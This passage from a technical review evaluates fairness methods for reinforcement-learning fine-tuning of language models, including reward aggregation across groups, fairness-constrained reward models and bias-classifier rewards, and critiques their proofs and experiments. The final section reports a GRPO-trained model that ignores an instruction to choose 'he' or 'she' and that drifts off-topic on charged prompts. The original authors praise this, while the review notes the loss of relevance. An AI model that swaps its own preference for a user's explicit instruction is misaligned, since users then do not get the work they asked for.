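| Random clusters | 0.0810 | 0.2870 |
| Reward-based clusters, no labels | 0.0715 | 0.2944 |
| EQPO, scaling by √N | 0.0526 | 0.3020 |
| EQPO, scaling by N | 0.0606 | 0.2716 |

Random clusters achieved more than half of the improvement that reward-based clusters made over weighting by dataset, even though random clusters cannot identify underserved patients. Some of the improvement may therefore be noise or a side effect of the rescaling. Scaling by N would cancel the effect of group size completely, but it produced weights that differed by several orders of magnitude and made training unstable. Scaling by the square root of N corrects less of the imbalance but did not lower F1.

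### Combining many groups' opinions

Diagnosing one group correctly does not conflict with diagnosing another correctly, but a single answer to an opinion question has to serve people who disagree. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained models to answer survey questions in a way that fits many groups at once. The groups were countries in the GlobalQA dataset and American demographic groups in the OpinionQA dataset.

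The model reads a question and outputs either a probability for each answer option or a ranking of the options. A small predictor, trained beforehand on the groups' survey data, estimates how each group would answer. Group g's reward r_g is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the output matches this estimate. PPO needs a single reward, so the developer must choose how to combine the groups' rewards:

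- The average rule uses their mean.
- The minimum rule uses the lowest one.
- The adaptive rule, APPA, gives more weight to groups that have had low rewards so far.

APPA keeps a running average h_g of each group's rewards, made up of 80 percent of the old value and 20 percent of the latest batch. From these it computes the weights

α_g = exp( (1 − h_g) / 0.1 ) / Σ exp( (1 − h_k) / 0.1 )

summed over all groups k. The combined reward for G groups is

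R = log( (1/G) Σ exp( α_g r_g ) )

With many groups the weights are small, and R behaves much like a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose there are two groups, one with a running average and current reward of 0.9 and the other with 0.7 for both. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the worse-served group gets about 92 percent of the influence on the update. It would get 50 percent under the average rule and 100 percent under the minimum rule.

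APPA switches to the plain average once the groups are nearly equal, meaning that a fairness index has reached 0.99. The index is the average of 1 / (1 + c²) over all questions, where c is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards for a question divided by their mean. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.985. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum of 1, although both groups are worse off, so a high index does not rule out levelling down.

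The worst-group alignment score is the lowest of the groups' average rewards, each calculated over all test questions. The average alignment score is the mean of those group averages.

| Task and model | Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA probabilities, Gemma-2-2B | Average | 0.9695 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| | Minimum | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| | Adaptive | 0.9994 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
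| GlobalQA probabilities, Qwen3-0.6B | Average | 0.9693 | 0.726 | 0.706 |
| | Minimum | 0.9993 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| | Adaptive | 0.9996 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| GlobalQA rankings, Gemma-2-2B | Average | 0.8539 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| | Minimum | 0.8725 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| | Adaptive | 0.8911 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Llama-3.2-3B | Average | 0.6499 | 0.475 | 0.270 |
| | Minimum | 0.6786 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
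| | Adaptive | 0.7213 | 0.499 | 0.285 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and worst-group scores in all six GlobalQA comparisons. Its largest advantage over the average rule was 28 percent, for the worst-off country in Gemma's rankings. Results on OpinionQA were mixed. With Qwen, for example, the minimum rule had a higher average score for probabilities, 0.823 against 0.780.

These figures deserve some caution because Srewa and colleagues report no variation between training runs, and the predictor that supplied the rewards also supplied the correct answers for the test. On GlobalQA probabilities, the average rule's fairness index is exactly 0.0300 below the minimum rule's for all three models, and the paper does not explain why. The outputs are lists of numbers or letters, so the experiment cannot show any effect on the quality of prose.

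### Why the minimum rule can leave the worst-off group lower

On GlobalQA probabilities, the minimum rule made Gemma's groups almost perfectly equal, but the worst-off group scored 0.808, compared with 0.843 under the adaptive rule. This seems odd, because the minimum rule is meant to help the worst-off group.

One possible reason is that the rule and the score take the minimum at different stages. Suppose there are two groups and two questions. Policy A earns 0.6 from both groups on both questions. Policy B earns 0.9 from the first group and 0.5 from the second on one question, and the reverse on the other. Each group averages 0.7 under policy B, compared with 0.6 under policy A. But policy B's lowest reward on each question is 0.5, so a minimum taken question by question favours policy A. The fairness index also favours policy A, at 1 against 0.92. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by averaging each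 group's rewards before taking the minimum.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the adaptive rule reached almost the same fairness index. The minimum rule also discards information, since it treats an answer with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 the same as one with 0.5 and 0.6. Groups agree on many questions, so an answer that is better for the other groups often contains something useful for the worst-off group too. Srewa and colleagues likewise suggest that learning may stall when only one group's reward counts.

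### When the majority pays

Reweighting sacrifices the least quality when groups need the same skill. A model that learns to read X-rays of older patients probably reads those of younger patients better too, and in the X-ray data every group gained. Reweighting then makes scores more equal by raising the lower ones, without having to reduce the higher ones.

The majority does worse when groups want different things or when the weights leave it with too little signal. Under the worst-group objective, scores of 0.52 and 0.51 are better than 0.9 and 0.5, because the lowest score is 0.01 higher. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not call this levelling down, since one group benefits, but the other group loses 0.38. Similarly, in Llama's OpinionQA rankings, the minimum rule lifted the worst-off group 0.009 above its score under the adaptive rule, while the average over all groups was 0.065 lower.

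The adaptive rule can also give some groups lower scores than the plain average does. Srewa and colleagues found this with Gemma and Llama among the eight demographic groups they plotted for OpinionQA. None of the eight countries they plotted for GlobalQA scored lower than before training.

PPO can lower even the worst-off group's score. Before PPO, Srewa and colleagues had trained each model to give the answer most groups preferred. On OpinionQA rankings, Gemma's worst-group score was 0.318 after this first stage and between 0.309 and 0.315 after PPO, whichever rule they used. The average score rose from 0.471 to at least 0.500, so the gains went to other groups. Qwen's worst-group score also fell, from 0.239 to 0.230 under the adaptive rule. A larger weight makes a group's reward count more in the update, but it doesn't guarantee that the model finds an answer that serves the group better.

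## Building the fairness constraint into the reward model

Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), a method from Choi and colleagues, trains the reward model itself to predict people's preferences about equally well for every demographic group. The methods described so far take the reward model's scores as given and change how training uses them. Once FARO has trained the reward model, a developer can use it to train a text generator with PPO or GRPO, without a separate fairness term.

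### How a reward model becomes unfair

The comparisons that train a reward model rarely represent everyone equally. Choi and colleagues point to surveys that reach some groups more than others, unusual responses that few people rate, and prejudiced annotators. The standard loss carries this imbalance into the reward model because it averages over all comparisons. If 90 percent of raters prefer detailed answers and 10 percent prefer brief ones, a model that always rewards detail ranks 90 percent of the comparisons correctly but gets all of the minority's wrong.

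When preferences conflict, a single reward model can predict some groups' choices worse than others', even if the groups are equal in size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 56.2 percent accuracy and the other two groups' with 41.2 and 40.3 percent, both worse than guessing. Training a separate reward model for each cluster of similar preferences raised these figures to 63.5, 68.8 and 73.1 percent. The researchers call the first group a majority, but it was no larger than the others, so size cannot explain the difference.

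Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight leading reward models that developers use. They treated eight academic disciplines as groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. Each reward model scored every abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract to match the paper's title. All eight models gave some disciplines significantly higher average scores than others, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed. Most models favoured similar disciplines, which may reflect similar training data.

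The benchmark counts these differences as unfair because experts wrote all the abstracts. But as with Meta's prompt pairs, scores for different prompts can differ by an arbitrary offset that has no effect on the trained policy. Song and colleagues found unequal average scores but did not measure whether the models predict some groups' preferences less accurately. Their results also do not show that skewed preference data caused the differences.

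They also conclude that better reward models are fairer. The two models that ranked highest on a general leaderboard had the smallest gaps relative to their average scores, 12.5 and 9.8 percent, compared with 40 to 263 percent for the others. But these percentages depend on where each model's scale has its zero, and one model's figure was negative. The F-statistic, which compares differences between disciplines with variation within them, does not depend on the zero point. By that measure, the highest-ranked model was the second least fair of the eight.

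### What FARO equalises

For each comparison, let p = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people actually made. FARO limits how much the average of p may differ between groups. A developer chooses one of three constraints:

| Constraint | Quantity that must be nearly equal across groups | Inequalities for G groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average p in each group | 2(G − 1) |
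| Equalized odds | Average p in each group, separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly | 4(G − 1) |
| Counterfactual fairness | Average p in each group, separately for each of the K values of an unrestricted attribute such as age | 2K(G − 1) |

These names can mislead. In loan decisions, demographic parity ignores whether the decision is correct. Here, p always refers to the response people preferred, so demographic parity requires the model to be equally confident in the right answer for every group.

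FARO's equalized odds constraint can hold even when the model ranks one group's pairs much less accurately than another's. Suppose the model ranks 90 percent of one group's pairs correctly and 60 percent of another's, and p is always 0.8 for correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 for the rest. This satisfies equalized odds exactly but violates demographic parity, because average p is 0.75 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. In an October 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues had separated the pairs by people's choice instead of the model's ranking. Since y⁺ is by definition the response people chose, that would have put every pair in the same category and made equalized odds identical to demographic parity.

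The name "counterfactual fairness" is misleading too, because FARO never changes an attribute. The draft also calls this criterion "conditional fairness", which describes it better.

None of the three constraints concerns the quality of the text each group receives. A reward model may predict everyone's preferences equally well, but the generator can still serve one group badly if it rarely produces the answers that group prefers. Equal prediction also does not remove prejudice from the data, so if raters preferred stereotyped answers, a model that predicts their choices well will reward stereotypes.

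A reward model that gives every response the same score satisfies all three constraints, because p is then 0.5 for everyone. FARO avoids this only because it also minimises the ordinary preference loss.

### The objective and its optimisation

The ordinary loss for a reward model is L = −E[ log p ]. FARO looks for

min over r, max over λ ≥ 0 of L(r) + Σ λ_c ( g_c(r) − γ_c )

where g_c is the gap that constraint c limits and γ_c is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. Each constraint has its own weight λ_c, which the method learns. The developer therefore decides how large a gap is acceptable, instead of guessing how heavily to penalise it.

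A fairness test would normally count the pairs the model ranks correctly, meaning those where p is above 0.5. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves this count the same, so the count has no useful gradient. The average of p is a smooth substitute that FARO can differentiate directly, without a policy gradient at this stage.

The gap in average p can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues claim it never is. If p is 0.51 for every pair in one group and 0.49 for every pair in another, the gap in average p is 0.02, but the model ranks every pair correctly for the first group and none for the second.

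FARO compares each group with a single reference group to limit the number of constraints. Three genders and three employment categories make nine combined groups, so demographic parity needs 16 inequalities instead of the 72 for comparing every pair. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference group can differ from each other by at most 0.04.

The optimisation alternates between the reward model and the weights:

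1. Start with every λ_c at zero and train the reward model until the combined loss has almost stopped falling.
2. Measure the gaps. Raise the weight of each constraint in proportion to how far its gap exceeds the tolerance, or lower the weight if the gap is within the tolerance. Keep all weights between zero and a fixed maximum R.
3. Train the reward model again with the new weights, and repeat for T rounds.
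4. Average the parameters of the T reward models.

Suppose average p is 0.80 in the reference group and 0.70 in another, and the tolerance is 0.02. The gap of 0.10 exceeds the tolerance by 0.08, so a step size of 5 raises the weight from 0 to 0.40. If the next round narrows the gap to 0.01, the weight falls by 0.05 to 0.35.

Levelling down is possible here too. Lowering the reference group's average to 0.72 would meet the tolerance just as well as raising the other group's to 0.78. The ordinary loss makes levelling down less likely but does not prevent it.

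### The guarantee for the reward model

Choi and colleagues prove that the finished reward model exceeds its tolerances by at most a small amount, ε. It consists of the error left by stopping each round of training early, a term that shrinks as R/√T, and a sampling error inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size. Ignoring constants, the sampling error at 95 percent confidence is about 0.17 for a group with 100 comparisons and 0.017 for one with 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, even though they usually need it most.

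The proof also assumes that the gaps are convex functions of the model's parameters, because otherwise averaging the parameters of several models might not keep the gaps small. FARO limits each gap in both directions, so a difference between two groups and its negative would both have to be convex. That is possible only if the difference is a linear function of the parameters, which it is not in a neural network. Each round also starts from random parameters, and averaging networks trained from different starting points can give a model that is worse than any of them. The October draft lets developers instead keep the single model that performs best on validation data. This is more sensible in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

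### How far a policy's unfairness can drift

A generator trained on the reward model stays near the reference model because of the KL penalty. For a policy π and reference model π₀, Choi and colleagues derive the bound

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π₀) + √( 2 KL(π ‖ π₀) )

where Δ is the largest gap between groups in how often some outcome occurs. They use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). A gap involves two groups, and doubling this amount gives the last term.

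A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5, or about 0.25 if the reference model has a gap of 0.3. The divergence adds up over a response, so an average of 0.0025 per token reaches 0.5 after 200 tokens. Choosing the best of ten sampled responses, as one experiment does, can produce a divergence of up to 1.4.

The bound can also fail for small groups if Δ compares rates within each group, because the divergence is an average over all prompts. Suppose a group accounts for a tenth of the prompts, and training raises its share of stereotyped answers from 25 to 75 percent while leaving the other groups' share at 25 percent. The divergence can be as low as 0.55 on that group's prompts and zero on the others, so the average is 0.055. The bound on the gap is then 0.33, but the true gap is 0.5.

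The bound does not depend on how fair the reward model is, so the same limit applies to a generator trained on any reward model, however biased.

### Whether fairness passes from reward to policy

Another theorem is meant to supply this link. It compares two policies trained with the same β from the same reference model, one on a FARO reward model and the other on an ordinary one:

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε

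The proof starts from the known optimum under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, a larger difference in reward between two responses gives a larger difference in their odds relative to the reference model. From this, Choi and colleagues infer that a reward model with smaller gaps between groups always produces a policy with smaller gaps between groups. The whole proof depends on this assumption, called monotonicity. In the October draft, Choi and colleagues stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions", but the February version omits these words.

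The assumption is false in general because the reward model's gap and the policy's gap are different quantities. Suppose β is 1 and a generator can give only two answers to each prompt, one of which the user prefers. Training then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers from the reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
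| Average p, constrained reward model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Preferred answers after training on it | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Average p, ordinary reward model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Preferred answers after training on it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The constrained reward model predicts both groups' preferences equally well, but the generator trained on it serves them less equally than the one trained on the ordinary reward model. This is because the reference model rarely gives group b the answers it prefers, and the constraint removes the stronger reward needed to make those answers more common.

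A generator can also improve faster for one group than for another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a generator usually produces, however accurately it ranks them. In their theorem, the minimum time for a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. FARO's p depends on how much scores differ, but FARO measures it on pairs in the preference data, not on the generator's own responses. The generator could therefore improve at very different rates for two groups with the same average p.

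Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied a related problem with simulated robots. In one test, they fitted a reward model to each of 12 simulated users who wanted a robot to run at different speeds. Training a policy directly on each user's reward model gave an average satisfaction score of 0.341, while starting from policies already trained for other users raised it to 0.514. Across their experiments, much of the improvement went to users whom direct training had served badly. The effect may differ for text, but it shows that a user can have their own reward model and still get a poor policy.

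A developer could avoid the step from reward to policy by constraining the generator directly. Choi and colleagues describe a DPO version that replaces p with the corresponding probability under DPO's implicit reward, which depends on the policy, but they report no experiments with it. This version would still equalise how well the policy ranks recorded pairs, not the quality of the text it writes.

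### The Pareto frontier

Choi and colleagues also prove that varying β and the tolerances produces a Pareto frontier between error and unfairness. They argue that the possible settings form a closed and bounded set, so the possible outcomes do too. Any such set contains at least one outcome that no other outcome beats on both criteria.

This is true of almost any method with adjustable settings. If every setting gave an error rate of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, that single outcome would be the entire frontier. The theorem does not show how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap, which settings lie on the frontier, or whether an ordinary reward model would do better. The researchers also call the frontier continuous, but their proof does not rule out jumps, where a slightly smaller gap means much lower accuracy.

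### Experiments with multiple-choice questions

The researchers turned three small language models (Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B) into reward models by training them on PRISM, a collection of human preferences that records the raters' demographics. They then tested the reward models on the stereotype benchmark BBQ, using both its ambiguous questions and those that supply the missing information. Each reward model scored every answer option, and the highest-scoring option counted as its answer.

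| Model | Bias, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 14.73 | 63.91 | 83.20 |
| Gemma, demographic parity | 6.81 | 63.20 | 83.93 |
| Gemma, equalized odds | 12.96 | 63.72 | 82.71 |
| Gemma, counterfactual fairness | 10.55 | 62.86 | 83.10 |
| Phi, original | 11.91 | 42.14 | 71.92 |
| Phi, demographic parity | 9.15 | 46.55 | 71.99 |
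| Phi, equalized odds | 10.86 | 44.01 | 70.05 |
| Phi, counterfactual fairness | 9.01 | 45.92 | 71.73 |
| Qwen, original | 11.44 | 58.97 | 74.14 |
| Qwen, demographic parity | 9.11 | 59.18 | 75.11 |
| Qwen, equalized odds | 10.87 | 57.66 | 74.06 |
| Qwen, counterfactual fairness | 8.04 | 58.91 | 73.12 |

Every constraint lowered bias on ambiguous questions, and accuracy rarely fell by more than one percentage point. Demographic parity more than halved Gemma's bias. Equalized odds had the smallest effect on all three models, which is consistent with that constraint being weak.

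The bias score is the percentage of questions with a stereotyped guess minus the percentage with a guess against the stereotype. Combining it with accuracy shows how each kind of guess changed. Taking the table's figures for Gemma at face value, demographic parity reduced stereotyped guesses from about 25 to 22 percent of ambiguous questions, while guesses against the stereotype rose from 11 to 15 percent. More than half of the improvement in the score therefore came from new errors against the stereotype. In the examples the researchers print, the trained model correctly replies that the answer can't be determined, but overall it did this no more often than before. Phi's results are more encouraging because it declined to guess more often.

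The starting figures for Gemma are doubtful. Choi and colleagues took them from published results rather than measuring them. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model, lists an accuracy of 83.20 on ambiguous questions and 69.31 on clear ones. The table above has 83.20 under clear questions, and its 63.91 looks like 69.31 with two digits swapped. If only the original model's row is wrong, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 20 points, from 83.20 to 63.20. If the columns are swapped for all the Gemma models, accuracy on clear questions fell from 69.31 to 63.20. Either way, the claim that Gemma kept its accuracy is unreliable. Google also tested the model differently, showing it four worked examples before each question.

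A more basic problem for all three models is that the researchers compared their reward models with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint. Training on PRISM might have reduced bias by itself. There is also no obvious reason for the constraint to weaken the stereotypes that BBQ tests, since it concerns equal prediction across groups of raters and those stereotypes are about the people in a question.

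The paper's one comparison with an unconstrained model uses census records instead of text. In predicting whether people have jobs, the demographic parity constraint reduced the gap in positive predictions from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.877 to 0.889. This supports the claim that the constraint can narrow the gap it targets without making predictions less accurate.

### The β sweep and the toxicity test

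Choi and colleagues traced the frontier for Gemma by varying β and plotting the remaining gap against accuracy on ambiguous questions. They recommend values between 0.03 and 0.1. In the October draft, they had reported unexpected sensitivity around 0.05, in the middle of that range, and suggested that tuning might be the cause. The plot covers only FARO reward models, so it compares FARO settings with each other but not with ordinary training. The paper does not name the algorithm used to train the policy for this sweep.

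The only test of longer text used HolisticBias, a set of sentences in which people mention their identity, such as "I'm a woman who is hard of hearing." For each sentence, the language model wrote ten replies and the reward model chose one. A separate classifier scored the replies for toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity of the chosen replies divided by that of ordinary replies, so lower is better.

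| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Toxicity fell substantially for Gemma but only slightly for Phi and Qwen. Equalized odds gave the lowest ratio for both Gemma and Phi but was the least effective constraint on BBQ, so we can't tell from either test which constraint is best. The researchers do not explain how they chose replies for the original models, which had no trained reward model. They also did not rate the replies for helpfulness or detail, and the least toxic of ten replies may be the blandest.

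Both tests are weak evidence about a generator trained on a FARO reward. One test only involves choosing a multiple-choice option, so it produces no text. The other selects from ten replies that the original model was already likely to write, which largely protects fluency. Under PPO or GRPO, the generator would keep moving toward whatever the reward model overrates, and its text could deteriorate in ways that neither test would detect.

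## Rewarding responses that a classifier scores as less biased

The simplest fairness reward comes from a classifier that scores how biased or toxic a single response is. It requires no user groups or matched prompts. Responses to the same prompt get different scores, so the reward still provides a training signal after GRPO's standardisation. But a response can score well without answering the prompt, and the classifier's biases become part of the reward.

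### A toxicity reward that recognises identity terms

Early rewards of this kind targeted toxicity, meaning insults, threats and slurs. Toxicity classifiers learn from comments labelled by people, and many toxic comments online attack minorities. A classifier may therefore give text a higher toxicity score because it contains words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and a generator trained on these scores would learn to avoid such words even in friendly text.

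In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal and Schmitt (2022) tried to correct this. They used about 1.8 million comments from a news commenting platform to train BERT, a language model suited to classification, on six tasks at once: detecting whether a comment is toxic, what kind of toxicity it contains, and which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations it mentions. Learning to recognise mentions of Muslims, for example, should make the model less likely to mistake them for insults. Only the toxicity output, r, serves as the reward.

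They then trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO and the reward

R = r − β log( π / π₀ )

where r is positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. Instead of a value model, they used as a baseline the reward of the response GPT-2 gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They raised β by up to 1 percent at each step when the KL divergence exceeded 18, and lowered it when the divergence was smaller. Responses had at most 20 tokens, so a divergence of 18 allowed the chosen tokens to become about 2.5 times as probable, on average, as under the original model. This is a loose limit.

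The share of test prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 20 fell from 70.0 to 4.0 percent for toxic prompts and from 23.4 to 0.5 percent for harmless ones. For Wikipedia sentences about African Americans it fell from 44.7 to 1.8 percent, and for those about European Americans from 37.4 to 1.8 percent. But Faal and Schmitt did not train a generator with an ordinary toxicity classifier for comparison, so their results do not show whether the identity tasks helped.

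### Harm to text by and about minorities

Two studies from the previous year prompted this work. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, all without reinforcement learning. They trained it further on non-toxic text, steered its word choices with a classifier (a method called PPLM), steered them with a second language model (GeDi), or picked the least toxic of ten outputs.

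They then measured how well the models predicted tweets that people had written. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English tweets as on equivalent White-aligned tweets. At GeDi's strongest settings, it was almost 400 times as high.

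In generated text, crowdworkers also found that detoxified models lost more quality when the prompt was in African American English, and that their continuations strayed from the topic most. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, because annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language. Reward models for general quality may have a similar weakness. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which these models were about 4 percent less accurate on text in African American English.

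Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar harm at DeepMind, again without reinforcement learning. They removed documents that a classifier scored as toxic and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22 percent of the documents. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, rose by 7 percent on the least toxic documents and by 34 percent on the most toxic. Its accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Some of this decline may come from the smaller training set.

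The loss rose more for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, filtering increased the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Human raters still found the generated text almost as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4 percent. Ratings of a model's typical output can therefore miss an increase in loss that is concentrated in particular topics or dialects.

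Human raters also found the filtered model's remaining "toxic" output mostly harmless. Of the texts that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score beyond that point would have been removing harmless text.

A classifier reward could cause the same harm, but we can't tell from Faal and Schmitt's perplexity figures whether it did, because they measured the perplexity of text the model generated rather than text people wrote.

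| Prompts about | GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 71.18 | 77.69 |
| Men | 73.49 | 76.22 |
| European Americans | 83.58 | 83.28 |
| African Americans | 83.44 | 78.23 |
| Asian Americans | 81.39 | 78.72 |
| Latino Americans | 81.12 | 74.17 |
| Religion | 71.18 | 95.06 |

Perplexity rose by a third for religion, although the starting figure is the same as the one for women and may be a copying error. It fell for African, Asian and Latino Americans, which could mean the text improved or became more predictable. A model that could no longer handle African American English at all might still do well on this test.

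Even perplexity on human text can fail to reveal serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that rejects some of a model's outputs, and a similar proof works for the optimum under a KL penalty. At that optimum, a classifier penalty of at most λ makes a text at most exp(λ/β) times less likely, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most λ/(βn). Suppose a faulty classifier flags every text about women, and the penalty makes such texts up to 100 times less likely. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most ln(100)/100 = 0.046 per token, so perplexity rises by less than 5 percent, even though the model would rarely write about women unless asked. Methods such as GeDi can exceed this limit because they alter the probabilities at every token.

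### The prompts and reward model of BiasGRPO

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, used a classifier for social bias instead of toxicity and compared GRPO with DPO and PPO. Their 20,999 training prompts come from three sources:

- 10,000 are questions that touch on social groups, such as why some communities have better internet access than others. An earlier dataset supplied 1,145 of them, and commercial language models wrote the other 8,855.
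- 10,000 are the first eleven tokens of online comments, from harmless to highly toxic.
- 999 describe two people and ask something the text does not reveal. One says that a White woman fought with a Black woman and asks which of them yelled a lot.

To build the reward model, the researchers arranged 2,930 sentences from three bias benchmarks in 9,000 overlapping sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. A ranking algorithm converted these choices into scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means least biased, and RoBERTa, a small network, learned to predict the scores. A sentence calling Arabs violent scored 0, and one praising a chess player's strategy scored 0.96. "The parking attendant is an inattentive parent" scored only 0.61, so the score probably reflects pleasantness as well as bias.

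To check the classifier, the researchers scored 1,000 texts with it and compared the results with the "identity attack" scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The rank correlation was 0.47, the highest of the six bias and toxicity models they tested (the next was 0.38), but the two classifiers could still disagree about many individual texts.

Reddy and colleagues argue that GRPO suits bias reduction because nobody has to define a perfectly unbiased answer. The method samples four responses to each prompt, and the least biased one gets a positive advantage even if all four are biased. But GRPO also favors some responses over others when all four are harmless, even if their scores differ only because of errors in the reward model.

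Those errors may have been large. The reward's standard deviation averaged 0.067 during GRPO training and 0.143 during PPO training, which the researchers take as evidence that GRPO is more stable. They do not say whether both figures measure the same kind of variation. Rewards for four responses to one prompt would naturally vary less than rewards for a batch of responses to different prompts. If the GRPO figure refers to responses to one prompt, their rewards varied by slightly less than the reward model's typical error of about 0.08.

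### Results on two models

The main experiments used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that had not yet been trained on human preferences. The next table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts and accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. The main version of GRPO used four responses per prompt.

| Measure | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO, 2 responses | GRPO, 4 responses | GRPO, 8 responses |
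|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, prompts about social groups (BOLD) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0243 | 0.0140 | 0.0124 |
| Toxicity, general web prompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0242 | 0.0198 | 0.0115 |
| Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 41.4% |

With four responses, GRPO scored best on all three bias measures, and its advantage over DPO and PPO was statistically significant. It halved toxicity on BOLD. A different reward model, trained on human annotations, also improved every measure, so the gains do not depend entirely on the language models' judgments of bias.

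The BBQ results are less impressive than they look. Each question has three options, and the right answer to every ambiguous question is that the text doesn't give enough information. Random guessing would therefore score 33.3 percent, more than the main GRPO model did. The sentences for the reward model also came partly from BBQ, among other benchmarks, and the researchers chose the 999 ambiguous training prompts to resemble BBQ questions.

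The number of responses per prompt made a large difference. With only two, GRPO did worse than DPO on every measure. Reddy and colleagues conclude that GRPO succeeds mainly because it compares several varied responses. But a model that generates eight responses per prompt also trains on four times as much text as one that generates two, and the experiment does not separate these effects. All the methods also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

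The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. GRPO again reduced toxicity, from 0.0169 to 0.0125 on BOLD and from 0.0368 to 0.0276 on general prompts. But all three methods lowered accuracy on BBQ, from 48.69 percent to 48.65 with PPO, 48.27 with DPO and 47.15 with GRPO. Reddy and colleagues suggest that 999 ambiguous prompts were too few for Llama to learn from. That could explain why Llama did not improve, but not why its accuracy fell. The method that reduced toxicity most also lowered BBQ accuracy most, so making a model less toxic may not make it rely less on stereotypes.

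### The claim of no loss in capability

Reddy and colleagues say developers can use their reward model without any loss of capability. Their evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Phi-2 answered eight more questions correctly after GRPO. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from zero to 1.7 percentage points, so training probably did not make Phi-2 less accurate on this test.

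The Llama result is harder to trust. The original model and all three trained versions scored 95.47 percent. Such a high score for a small model, unchanged by three kinds of training, suggests that the answers depended on something other than knowledge, such as the position of the correct option.

In any case, a model can choose the right option and still write badly. TruthfulQA measures neither fluency nor relevance, and the study includes no human ratings of quality. Three printed examples suggest that relevance did suffer:

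- One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about an activist with "he" or "she". The original model and those trained with DPO and PPO wrote "he/she", while the GRPO model wrote "the activist".
- Another prompt said that there was a jihadist in the White House. The GRPO model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army.
- A sarcastic comment about Trump and communism led the GRPO model to write that China and the EU follow the rules, and that it had a question for the author.

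Reddy and colleagues regard the answer "the activist" as desirable safety behaviour. They argue that the instruction forces a choice between two genders, and that the model avoided this without refusing to answer. In their view, the stable TruthfulQA score shows that the model still understands prompts and departs from them only when they are biased. They also praise the change of subject in the second example and describe the third as respectful engagement.

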